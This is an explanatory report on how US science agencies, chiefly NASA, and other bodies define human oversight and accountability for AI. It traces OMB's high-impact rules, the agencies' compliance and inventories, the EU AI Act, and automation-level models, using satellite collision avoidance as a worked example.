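# Human Judgement and Accountability in Scientific and Engineering Agencies' Use of AI

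## What agencies mean by keeping people central and accountable

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement in which people monitor, check, correct, override or stop an AI system. Scientific and engineering agencies commonly promise in public that people will oversee their AI systems and that a person will be accountable for whatever those systems produce. NASA, the US space agency, has used AI for decades in jobs such as driving rovers and analysing satellite data, mostly in systems that engineers tested heavily before use. Ordinary staff now also have tools that write text and code on request, so the promise has to cover office work such as financial reports as well as spacecraft.

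### The 2024 town hall

At a town hall that NASA's leaders held for staff on 22 May 2024, David Salvagnini said, "The AI is not accountable for the outcome. The person is ..." (Wall, 2024, *Safety first*). Salvagnini had become the agency's first chief AI officer that month, a post created in response to a presidential order to all federal agencies. He said he would rather call the technology "assistive intelligence" because that name keeps people in charge. Payload's *NASA Stresses Responsible Use of AI In Town Hall* quoted him as saying, "We're not outsourcing our thinking to the AI."

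Salvagnini's example of good practice was the hurricane forecast, in which a map shows several possible paths for a storm, each from a different computer model. In the fuller version of his remarks, available in a transcript on the Elon Musk Podcast's *NASA will use AI in current and future spaceflight missions* (2024), he explained that forecasters compare the paths to work out which projection they can reasonably believe and how confidently they can assert it. He did not spell out that this depends on forecasters being able to see how much the projections differ, and so judge how far to trust any one of them. An employee who asks a chatbot for a summary usually gets only one answer, without alternatives to compare.

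He came closer to this difficulty when he discussed errors. Omissions worried him more than invented answers, since a reader may notice a false statement but can't easily notice data that the AI never consulted. In an interview for Federal News Network's *Meet something new for NASA*, he described testing a colleague's prototype with deliberately broad questions. The answers were narrow, and he noticed what was missing because he already knew the subject. He still held employees responsible for the completeness of an AI answer as well as its accuracy. Kate Calvin, then NASA's chief scientist, had said at the town hall that people spot a wrong autocorrected word at once because they know which word they meant, but that a generated paragraph outside their expertise still needs review. Employees can carry out the duty the two officials described only if they know the subject or have help from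 someone who does.

Salvagnini told Aerospace America that employees should choose a tool that suits the job, validate that the result is accurate, and understand the data behind it or at least the algorithm's general approach. He said at the town hall that users are accountable for the outcome when a vendor embeds AI in a product, and that the vendor is not, but he spoke of "shared responsibility" with contractors in the Aerospace America interview. The two remarks are compatible if the first concerns office software and the second concerns systems built for NASA, which the agency tests itself, but he did not make that distinction.

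NASA has kept this principle since Salvagnini's tenure ended. Kevin Murphy took over as acting chief AI officer on 30 November 2025, according to FedScoop's *NASA has a new acting AI and data chief*. In TechTarget's *GenAI's role in a return trek to the moon and beyond*, he said of generative systems that they "augment, they don't replace domain expertise". Salvagnini wanted to call these tools assistive, but NASA has begun to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" under an executive order of 29 September 2026, as Space.com reported in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (2026). The order keeps the government's existing definition of AI, so the new name covers the same tools.

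### NASA's 2021 ethics framework

NASA staff had written the principle down three years before the town hall. In *NASA Framework for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, McLarney, Gawdiak and colleagues (2021) proposed that the agency's AI should be fair; explainable and transparent; accountable; secure and safe; human-centric and societally beneficial; and scientifically and technically robust. Under the human-centric principle, they wrote that "At the current state of AI, humans must remain in charge", but added that future advances may cause NASA to reconsider.

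NASA took its wording about humans in charge almost unchanged from the advisory firm Gartner. The NASA team compared Gartner's principles with those of the Defense Department's Defense Innovation Board and a technology council of government and industry. They chose Gartner's set as their baseline because it generalised well and its elements did not overlap. Five of NASA's six principles are Gartner's with some extensions. The sixth, on scientific robustness, is NASA's own.

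In the commentary they added to the human-centric principle, McLarney and colleagues wrote that designers must take special care that human guidance enters "at the right decision points", because machines process information far faster than people do. At these points, they wrote, people can settle what matters most and "balance" the degree, span and timeliness of their control. The team did not define the three terms. A natural reading is that degree is how much a person can change, from only vetoing a plan to rewriting it; span is how many systems or decisions one person covers; and timeliness is whether the person's input arrives before the action takes effect.

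Human oversight has to balance thoroughness, coverage and speed, because the three compete. An engineer who examines every command closely can review only a few, and may delay urgent ones. Distance makes the conflict worse. Many of NASA's systems operate where human intervention arrives late. Under the framework, such systems should degrade or fail gracefully while they wait for guidance. People control these systems mostly in advance, by deciding what the machine may do alone and what should make it stop.

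NASA's 2021 framework classed all existing AI as "narrow", meaning below human ability, and distinguished it from human-level general intelligence and from "artificial super intelligence", which surpasses human ability. Despite its proviso about future advances, the framework named no test for when AI would have changed enough to reopen the question of who is in charge, and no official who would decide. These omissions are awkward because NASA now labels ordinary tools with a term close to "artificial super intelligence".

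The framework is also not binding. McLarney and colleagues explained that "must" marks a strong positive recommendation and that "shall" is reserved for formal policy. They broke this convention in several places, writing, for example, that data sets for learning systems "shall" have certification and that AI systems "shall" adhere to the scientific method. A reader who skips the definitions could easily take these for requirements. The framework was published as a technical memorandum, a NASA series for findings that are preliminary or of specialised interest, and McLarney and colleagues asked practitioners to follow it as closely as practical without overburdening a project with overhead.

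Formal policy was meant to follow the 2021 framework in early 2022. In its September 2024 compliance plan, NASA was still promising to publish or update directives covering the duties of its chief AI officer (NASA, 2024). In August 2026, NASA's AI ethics web page still presented the 2021 framework as the guide to how it uses AI. Binding duties come from other sources, chiefly federal rules on high-impact uses of AI.

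### Statements from other scientific bodies

Other scientific institutions have made much the same commitment in fewer words. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, says in its *Statement on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that "People, not systems, remain responsible for our most critical scientific judgement and decisions." It also requires "appropriate human oversight" and specialist review of AI-assisted findings. The National Academies Press, which publishes the US National Academies' reports, subjects all AI-assisted content to "rigorous human oversight" and leaves final decisions to qualified subject experts and publishing professionals. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, went furthest in its statement of 6 November 2025. It places all its AI use, in research and administration, under human oversight and has qualified staff review the outputs.

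These commitments differ more in scope than in tone. CSIRO's covers everything. The Royal Society's covers the most critical judgements but does not define "critical", so staff cannot tell from it who is responsible for the rest. The National Academies Press's statement mentions only content and publishing.

All three use adjectives where a working rule would need a quantity or a name. An outsider could not tell from the statements how rigorous oversight differs from ordinary oversight, how much time a reviewer gets, what a reviewer must look at, or whether the work stops if the reviewer objects. The Royal Society has promised a detailed internal policy and practical guidance for staff, which may settle some of this.

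CSIRO names its Chief Digital Officer as the accountable official for AI use. This makes accountability clearer, though a website that tracks Australian agencies' statements marks the sentence as template language, and one official for a whole organisation is far removed from any particular output. CSIRO also promises review, but the scale of scientific data makes this difficult. Calvin told the NASA town hall that scientists use AI to count trees across a continent because no person could count them all. No person could check them all either, so any review of such a count has to rely on samples or totals. CSIRO calls its arrangement "human-in-the-loop", which ordinarily suggests something stricter.

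### In, on and over the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in an automated process. A human in the loop must approve each output or action before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. A human over the loop sets the goals and limits and reviews results in aggregate, without looking at each case.

Wildfire smoke, another of Calvin's examples, shows the difference. Suppose an agency uses AI to find smoke in satellite images and send alerts to fire services. With a person in the loop, an analyst confirms each detection before the alert goes out. With a person on the loop, alerts go out automatically while an analyst watches the feed and can cancel them. With people over the loop, a team sets the detection threshold, then adjusts it after reviewing the month's false alarms and missed fires. The first arrangement gives a high degree of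 control over each alert, but its span is narrow and it adds some delay. The second depends almost entirely on timeliness, because an analyst who notices a false alert after the crews have left has exercised no control over it. The third has the widest span, but it doesn't correct individual errors as they happen.

The phrases do not specify which step the person controls. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) use their own working vocabulary to separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the smoke example, these would be estimating the probability that a grey patch is smoke, recommending an alert, deciding to send it and sending it. An agency can truthfully claim to have a human in the loop if an analyst confirms that the patch is smoke, even if every later step is automated.

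### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Official statements use "responsible" and "accountable" almost interchangeably. Salvagnini did so in one answer at the town hall, and the glossary by McLarney and colleagues has no entry for "accountable" or "human-in-the-loop". But responsibility and accountability can be separated, and different people may hold them.

Being responsible for a task means having the duty to do it. Being accountable for an outcome means having to explain and justify it and bear the consequences. Being liable means being open to a legal penalty or a claim for damages. For example, an engineer might use an AI tool to estimate the stress on a bracket, a lead engineer might sign the design, and the bracket might then fail. The first engineer was responsible for the analysis, and the lead is accountable for accepting it. Liability may fall on the agency, a contractor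 or nobody, depending on contracts and statutes. Software can carry out the analysis, but it cannot justify itself to an inquiry or bear the consequences, and Salvagnini's remark is right to that extent.

Agencies nonetheless differ on who is accountable. Salvagnini placed accountability with the person who uses the tool. McLarney and colleagues wrote that organisations and individuals must be accountable for the systems they create, which suggests the builders, and traced ultimate responsibility to an individual or perhaps a hierarchy of individuals. CSIRO placed it with a senior executive. These positions are compatible only if someone divides the work between user, builder and executive in advance. The NASA team saw the danger of leaving that division vague and asked project leads how they would avoid "unfair blame" when a person or an AI reaches the limit of its ability and hands over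 to the other. If the AI can never be accountable, people take all the blame for a bad handover, including anyone who received control too late to use it.

### From a principle to a rule

The conditions for applying this principle differ between kinds of work. In mission operations, people decide whether and how a vehicle flies or drives, often under time pressure. NASA used an internal AI tool called Holy Grail, which drew on ten domains of data, to help prepare recommendations on whether the Artemis II crewed lunar mission was ready to fly, according to FedScoop's *From space photography to mission readiness, NASA turns to AI*. In engineering design, a bad proposal may still fail a test before anyone depends on it. NASA is experimenting with generative AI for physics-based design, according to MeriTalk's *NASA Moves to Treat Data, Software as Strategic Assets for AI*. Forecasters have little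 time to deliberate over forecasts and warnings, but they soon find out whether they were right and have a long measured record to learn from. Written science, meaning papers, assessments and official reports, allows the most time for checking but may bring the least feedback, since an error can go uncorrected for years.

An official who wants to turn the principle into a rule for any of these has to settle five matters, which the Artemis II case illustrates. The first is whether the person keeps only the final go or no-go decision or also the earlier choice of which risks reach the people who make it. The second is who that person is, by name or post, and whether they know enough to notice an omission. The third is what evidence the person sees, since a recommendation alone gives them far less to judge than the records from ten data domains behind it. The fourth is how much time they have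 to read that evidence, and the fifth is their power to refuse. Salvagnini told the town hall that he had rejected his navigation app's suggested route that morning because he knew the traffic. He could do so without consequence, but an engineer who doubts a readiness recommendation shortly before launch needs to know in advance whether her objection stops the countdown.

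## Which AI uses the rules single out, and whether agencies comply

The binding federal rules on AI come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management. On 3 April 2025, OMB issued the current version, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21), which replaced a Biden administration memorandum. Much of the new memorandum is about adopting AI faster. Its strictest duties apply only to "high-impact" AI, and OMB left the oversight of other uses largely to each agency's own policy, so an agency's duties depend mostly on how it classifies a use.

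The September 2026 order on the term "super intelligence" leaves earlier documents unchanged, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026), so OMB's M-25-21 still stands as written.

### The "principal basis" test

AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on one of six groups of interests. An official must therefore judge how much a decision relies on the AI's output, and then what the decision can affect.

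Three of the six groups concern people's dealings with the state: civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; access to education, housing, credit, employment and similar programmes; and access to critical government services. Scientific and engineering work more often involves the other three: human health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; and strategic assets or resources, including high-value property. Because of this last group, a use can be high-impact even if it endangers nobody, for example if a wrong output could cause the agency to lose a spacecraft.

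OMB added that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight for the decision or action," so an agency can't avoid the classification simply by having an engineer approve each output. This is sensible, since human oversight is one of the safeguards the classification is supposed to trigger.

OMB also listed fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. Most concern matters such as policing, immigration, benefits and employment, but four reach well into science and engineering:

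- safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, emergency services and traffic control;
- movements of robots, vehicles, craft or industrial equipment that could significantly injure people;
- the transport, safety, design, development or use of hazardous chemicals or biological agents;
- the design, construction or testing of equipment, systems or public infrastructure that would pose a significant safety risk if it failed.

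An official who decides that a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons. The presumption that these uses are high-impact is limited, because it covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision. Whether the AI does so is the hardest part of the test, and the official has to settle it before the presumption applies.

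M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems or AI that staff use to carry out basic or applied research, unless the research aims to develop an AI application for the agency itself. OMB's definition of applied research covers any original investigation into how to meet a specific practical aim, which could describe much of the work at a science agency.

### Four invented cases

Suppose a toxicologist at an environmental agency has a chatbot summarise forty papers on a solvent. If she uses the summary only to decide which papers to read first, the use is not high-impact, because no significant decision depends on it. If her office then sets a drinking-water limit for the solvent largely from the summary, without going back to the papers, the summary has become a principal basis for a decision about human health. That use also falls in the hazardous-chemicals category. An agency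 that classifies the chatbot only once, when it buys it, will miss the second use because the software is the same.

A rover route planner proposes a path across Mars, and engineers approve it before they send the commands. OMB's category for robots and vehicles covers movements that could injure people, so it doesn't apply on Mars. The planner may still be high-impact under the general definition, even with the engineers' approval, because the rover is high-value property and will follow the planner's route. If the agency also uses the planner to drive a test rover around a yard where technicians are working, the category applies and the planner is presumed high-impact. The agency might argue that a rover on a science mission is carrying out research, which would put the planner outside the memorandum. That argument looks weak for software the agency developed for its own operations, but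 OMB did not address the case.

Whether a pressure-vessel design tool counts as high-impact depends on what the engineer does with its output. The engineer enters a pressure, temperature and volume, and the tool proposes a material, wall thickness and weld layout for a tank. The work belongs in the category for dangerous equipment because a burst tank can kill. If the engineer adopts the proposal after a quick look, the tool's output is clearly a principal basis for the design. If she recalculates the stresses by a conventional method and then tests the tank above its working pressure, her agency can argue that the design rests on the calculation and the test, and that the tool only supplied a starting point. But OMB wrote "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", so a decision can have several, and the tank's shape still came from the tool. The safer reading is that the use is high-impact,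 though an agency could defend the opposite conclusion.

The last case is a flood-warning model that estimates river levels from rainfall. A forecaster uses the estimate to decide whether to warn the public, so public safety is at stake. By day the forecaster can also see river gauges and a conventional model, and the agency may conclude that the AI is only one input among several. At night the agency may rely on the AI model to alert the forecaster. If the model's estimate is then too low, the forecaster isn't alerted, and nobody checks the gauges or makes a decision that an investigator could later examine. OMB's description of AI risks allows for this by including software that "silently declines to take an action". On such a night the AI output is the main basis for not warning anyone, even if it is a minor input during the day.

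### How a use can leave the high-impact class

OMB acknowledged in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision process in a high-impact category without being high-impact itself, if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. Elsewhere in the memorandum, OMB counted the risks from AI that "merely informs" a decision as real. It set no minimum practices for such AI, and gave no way to measure when output that informs a decision becomes a principal basis for it. An agency could devise a measure, perhaps by having staff make a sample of decisions without the AI and counting how many come out differently.

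The two parts of OMB's rule overlap awkwardly. An agency may not argue that a use escapes the rules because a person reviews the output, but it may argue that the output is not a principal basis because the person weighs it together with other evidence. Both arguments could describe the same analyst doing the same work. The second also depends on how people behave. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, so a procedure that lists other evidence does not establish that anyone used it.

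Agencies have made considerable use of this latitude. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies listed 110 uses in the 2025 federal AI inventory that fall in a category presumed to be high-impact but that they judged not to be. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

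Friedler's question would be easier to answer, but it would cover many more uses, such as an engineer consulting a chatbot in passing about a safety-related design. OMB would probably object, because it wanted duties to be proportional to risk. Her version would still exclude most office work, since it would apply only to decisions that affect the six groups of interests.

M-25-21 lists hiring and pre-employment screening among the uses it presumes to be high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management read the test narrowly, saying that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Agencies' own procedures vary. The Energy Department has a working group and a checklist for identifying high-impact uses, and the Transportation Department has a review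 committee that advises its chief data and AI officer, according to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025).

Some agencies now make more requirements depend on the "high-impact" label than OMB did. The Department of Homeland Security used to require human oversight for AI that affected rights or safety and for AI used in significant or final agency decisions. Its revised directive requires oversight when a use is high-impact, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. If a DHS official finds that an AI output is not a principal basis for a decision, the directive no longer requires a person to oversee it.

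### The seven minimum practices

An agency that classes a use as high-impact must follow seven practices. It must test the system under realistic conditions before deployment. If a vendor withholds the code, the model or the data, the agency can query the system and examine the answers, or supply test data and obtain the results. It must also complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, expected benefit, data quality, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, costs and schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who took no part in developing the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the remaining risk.

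Three further practices apply to daily operation. The agency must monitor the system for adverse effects and for changes in the software, data or setting. It must also train operators to interpret the output and act on it, and provide human oversight. The remaining two practices let people affected by a decision obtain a timely human review and appeal, and let users and the public send feedback. Appeals make sense for a refused benefit, but they offer little protection against a badly designed tank, because the people it endangers usually don't know that anyone made a decision.

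OMB's oversight clause requires "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases", but OMB defines neither "suitable" nor "human oversight". The agency must also provide a fail-safe against significant harm, but only when practicable and consistent with its existing practices. OMB accepts that some safety mechanisms must act without waiting for approval. An agency could claim to satisfy the clause by having an engineer approve every rover drive or a manager read a page of statistics each month. The clause does not specify which decision is left to a person, what evidence they see, how long they have, or whether they can refuse.

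OMB also does not collect this information afterwards. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to answer nine questions about risk management for each high-impact use in full deployment. The questions cover testing, the impact assessment, potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe, appeals and feedback. All but one are tick-box questions. Agencies do not have to report who reviews the outputs, how many that person reviews or how often they reject one. An agency could answer all nine questions favourably without describing any human oversight of individual outputs.

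Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. The agency must let people opt in and out where possible, and follow the practices where practicable. OMB set no maximum size or length for a pilot.

A chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision, must recertify the waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. If a high-impact use does not meet every minimum practice and has no waiver or pilot exemption, the agency must safely stop using the AI function.

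### The April 2026 deadline

OMB gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to put the practices in place or stop using the AI. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The deadline clearly had some effect. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the risk fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and it retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet federal standards.

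NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails. But according to its updated inventory, staff were still developing monitoring protocols and nobody had completed an independent review. M-25-21 makes that review part of the impact assessment, which an agency must finish before deployment. Unless the use was an exempt pilot or had a waiver, NASA should have stopped it until the work was done. A NASA spokeswoman later told FedScoop that all the agency's uses had completed an impact assessment. She may have been describing work done after the inventory update, or a NASA assessment that did not include the independent review OMB requires.

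Other science agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying AI uses. In April, the Energy Department changed two Microsoft assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, from high-impact to not high-impact. It did not answer FedScoop's questions. The change may well be correct, because a general office assistant has no fixed connection to any consequential decision. But laboratory staff can use such an assistant for many tasks, some closer to the drinking-water case than to sorting a reading list, and one label covers them all. The Environmental Protection Agency made the same change for a records system. The agency had one deployed high-impact use, which had not yet met all the requirements.

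FedScoop found only one waiver in active use among the science agencies it described. The Energy Department waived the independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though the tool needed no waiver because the department had classed it as not high-impact. The Commerce Department, whose National Weather Service issues flood warnings, had not posted an updated inventory and did not respond.

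### What the inventories include and omit

The federal inventory is the main public record of how agencies classify their AI. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. ExecutiveGov reported that the total had more than doubled in a year, while FedScoop put the rise at nearly 70 per cent. FedScoop also reported that about 12 per cent of the entries are high-impact, which is consistent with the count of 445 in AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, an independent register of the inventory. In 2024, the share was roughly 16 per cent under the Biden administration's differently worded categories. If the figures are right, agencies accepted 445 uses as high-impact and ruled out 110 others that were presumed to be, or about one for every four accepted.

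NASA accounts for some of the growth. It listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. Its spokeswoman attributed the jump to changed reporting, mainly the inclusion of research and development, rather than to a change in how much AI the agency used. NASA's total has varied before. FedScoop's *Agency AI inventories not comprehensive, accurate, GAO reports* reports that in late 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 375 public NASA uses when the consolidated federal list showed 33. These totals are too unstable to be a good measure of how fast NASA is adopting AI.

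Only one of the 425 uses was high-impact. NASA had identified three as potentially high-impact but concluded that they did not meet the criteria. Its spokeswoman said that strict safety standards for human spaceflight keep most of the agency's AI in research and out of operations. This is plausible, and NASA's *AI Inventory* (2026) also describes many of the listed activities as still in formulation or development. The low number therefore reflects how little AI NASA says it has deployed, and it could rise quickly as projects leave the laboratory.

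The explanation does not fit Holy Grail, the readiness tool for the crewed Artemis II mission. NASA had used it in operations, but FedScoop did not find the name Holy Grail, or that of its platform, Luna, in the inventory NASA updated on 14 May 2026. NASA may have listed it under another description. Troy LeBlanc, chief information officer of NASA's Johnson Space Center, said that Holy Grail does not answer the go or no-go question or replace flight controllers' judgement. But a use can be high-impact even when people exercise judgement. NASA could more reasonably argue that officials based their decision on the underlying records, not on the tool's summary of them. The strength of that argument would depend on how often they consulted the records.

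The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US reactors, listed only four uses of AI, none of which it considered high-impact. Its chief data officer, Basia Sall, said in FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026), "We have a lot of different use cases, but we rolled them up." She said that most were pilots. OMB allows agencies to report twenty common kinds of use collectively, including first drafts, computer code and summaries of long reports, provided that no use is high-impact. Pilots of any other kind need their own entries. Sall did not say which kinds the NRC had combined, so it is unclear whether its list complies. The NRC says that AI is not a substitute for professional judgement at the agency, but an outsider can't check this from four general entries, because OMB's test for high-impact use depends on the decision that each output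 supports.

Other inventories have similar gaps. The FBI has 139 approved uses, more than double the number in its public list, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). Longer lists would solve only part of the problem. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) notes that descriptions are typically a single sentence and lack details of how agencies use each system. For example, a reader who sees "flood prediction model" in an inventory cannot tell whether the model alerts a forecaster overnight.

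### What auditors found in 2026

Auditors can ask for the documents behind an inventory entry. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reported that the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration examined five deployed high-impact systems at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Two had no documented impact assessment, and the IRS had assessed the other three under guidance that predated M-25-21. Staff said they had checked data quality for all five systems but had records of such testing for only one. The IRS agreed to complete the missing assessments by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline.

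The IRS staff may have done the checks they described, but without records, neither the official who accepts the risk nor a later investigator can know what the checks covered. The sample is only five systems at a tax agency, and selecting tax returns for examination is very different from engineering, but the result is still useful to anyone reading the inventories.

GAO found more basic failures at the Small Business Administration, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. The agency had used AI since at least 2021 but published its first inventory in March 2026, and it had no settled procedures for reporting its uses. GAO has also examined the Defense Department, which does not have to publish an inventory and reported 378 uses in February 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated October 2026, recommended that the department's chief AI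 office define roles and responsibilities in the forum where officials resolve questions about responsible AI, and address gaps in its workforce.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 describes human oversight in more detail. For systems it classes as "high-risk", Articles 14 and 26 divide the duty of oversight between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to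 think it presents a serious risk.

These articles cover the reviewer's knowledge and power to refuse, which OMB covers only with the word "suitable". They set no minimum review time and no share of errors that a reviewer should catch. They also do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

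Under the EU's rules, a system in a listed field is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. "Materially influence" should cover more systems than OMB's "principal basis", since an output can influence a decision without being one of its main grounds. In engineering, however, the EU's class is sometimes narrower than OMB's, because it covers AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products. The pressure-vessel design tool is not a component of the tank, so it would probably fall outside the EU's class, even though OMB presumes such design work to be high-impact. The tank itself would still have to meet EU law on pressure equipment.

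The two sets of rules also treat research differently. OMB excludes the use of AI to carry out research, with any software. The EU exempts systems and models that were developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A commercial chatbot does not qualify for the EU exemption just because a scientist uses it, but it would face the high-risk duties only if its intended purpose were high-risk. The EU also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, whereas OMB exempts pilots. A flood model that hydrologists built purely for research would lose the EU exemption once an agency began using it to issue public warnings. The agency would then have to check whether that new purpose is on the EU's high-risk list.

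## Which decisions a person should keep

OMB's high-impact test identifies uses of AI that need human oversight, but an agency still has to decide which steps within each use a person should take. Engineers worked on this question long before machine learning became common, mostly for aircraft, power stations and remotely controlled vehicles.

### Levels of automation

The best-known scale for dividing work between people and machines comes from research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators control such vehicles through a computer that does part of the job itself. Fully autonomous robots were beyond the technology of the time, so they recommended adding modest computer aids and leaving people with at least the higher-level planning and decisions. They also set out ten levels of automation, which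 later authors have reproduced in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
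| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own criteria call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone |

A human is in the loop up to level 5, and on the loop at levels 6 and 7.

Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when nobody responds. If an engineer is away from her desk, the spacecraft stays on its course at level 5 but changes course at level 6. Neither default is always safer, so a designer choosing between them should ask which outcome would be worse if the reviewer were absent.

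Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he expected. A single scale implies that more automation always means less human control. It also gives one number to a system that may automate some parts of a job completely and others not at all.

### The four-stage model

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The designer sets the degree of automation separately for each stage. For example, a weather radar can collect data without human help while a forecaster still writes the warning.

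Automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, so Parasuraman and colleagues would judge a design first by how it affects operators' mental workload, situation awareness (how well they know what is going on), complacency and skill. They would then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. For air traffic control, they recommended a high degree of automation in gathering and analysing information, but would allow such a high degree in decisions only where the risk was low.

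An experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) supports treating the stages separately. Participants shared a simulated control task with a computer, with the work divided in different ways. While everything worked normally, they benefited most when the computer carried out the actions. When the automation failed, however, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Performance was also worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Adding a person to a stage can therefore make it worse, although results from a laboratory simulation may not carry over to experienced flight controllers.

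### Collision avoidance, stage by stage

Satellite operators have to watch for close approaches, called conjunctions, with other objects and move a satellite if the risk is too high. NASA describes each step in its handbook of best practices, revised in August 2026. The handbook is advice for operators generally, while a separate directive, NPR 8079.1, sets the requirements for spacecraft that NASA owns, develops or operates.

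Sensors and software do nearly all of the information gathering. US Space Command keeps a catalogue of tracked objects, and operators send in their satellites' predicted paths, at least three times a day for the lowest orbits. Screening software then moves an imaginary ellipsoid along each satellite's path and lists every object that enters it. No human team could make these comparisons by hand. But the software can't account for other operators' unannounced manoeuvres, so its results depend on operators sharing their plans.

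In the analysis stage, software estimates the probability of a collision. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction and large compared with the objects, a simple approximation works:

Pc ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here Pc is the probability of collision, R is the combined radius of the two objects, d is the predicted miss distance and σ is the uncertainty in their relative position. Suppose R is 10 metres and d is 300 metres. With an uncertainty of 200 metres, the probability is about 1 in 2,500. If better tracking halves the uncertainty and the predicted miss distance stays the same, the probability falls to about 1 in 18,000.

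With an uncertainty of 2,000 metres, the collision probability falls further, to about 1 in 80,000, but only because the operator has very little idea where the objects are. A low probability can therefore mean either that a collision is unlikely or that the objects' positions are poorly known. NASA recommends a separate check on whether the data are good enough to act on, and warns that a manoeuvre based on poor data could make matters worse. It would usually reject a predicted position if the prediction covered a longer period than the tracking data used to make it. An operator who automated the probability calculation without this check could miss a dangerous approach.

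The decision stage combines judgement with simple rules that software can apply. NASA recommends acting if the probability of collision exceeds 1 in 10,000 at the commitment point, the latest time an operator can decide and still complete a manoeuvre before the closest approach. The manoeuvre should reduce the probability to about 3 in a million or lower, without raising it above 1 in 10,000 for any other approach.

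When to manoeuvre is harder to automate. Operators who wait often find that they don't need to manoeuvre, because further tracking reduces most estimated risks, but a late manoeuvre is larger and more disruptive than an early one. NASA offers no clear rule for when to act, and notes that practical matters such as staffing often decide it. If the other object is also an active satellite, the two operators have to agree which one will move, since two independent manoeuvres could put the satellites on a collision course. In a briefing on its practice, NASA makes each satellite's owner or operator responsible for the manoeuvre decision. Johnson Space Center makes the decision for the agency's human spaceflight missions.

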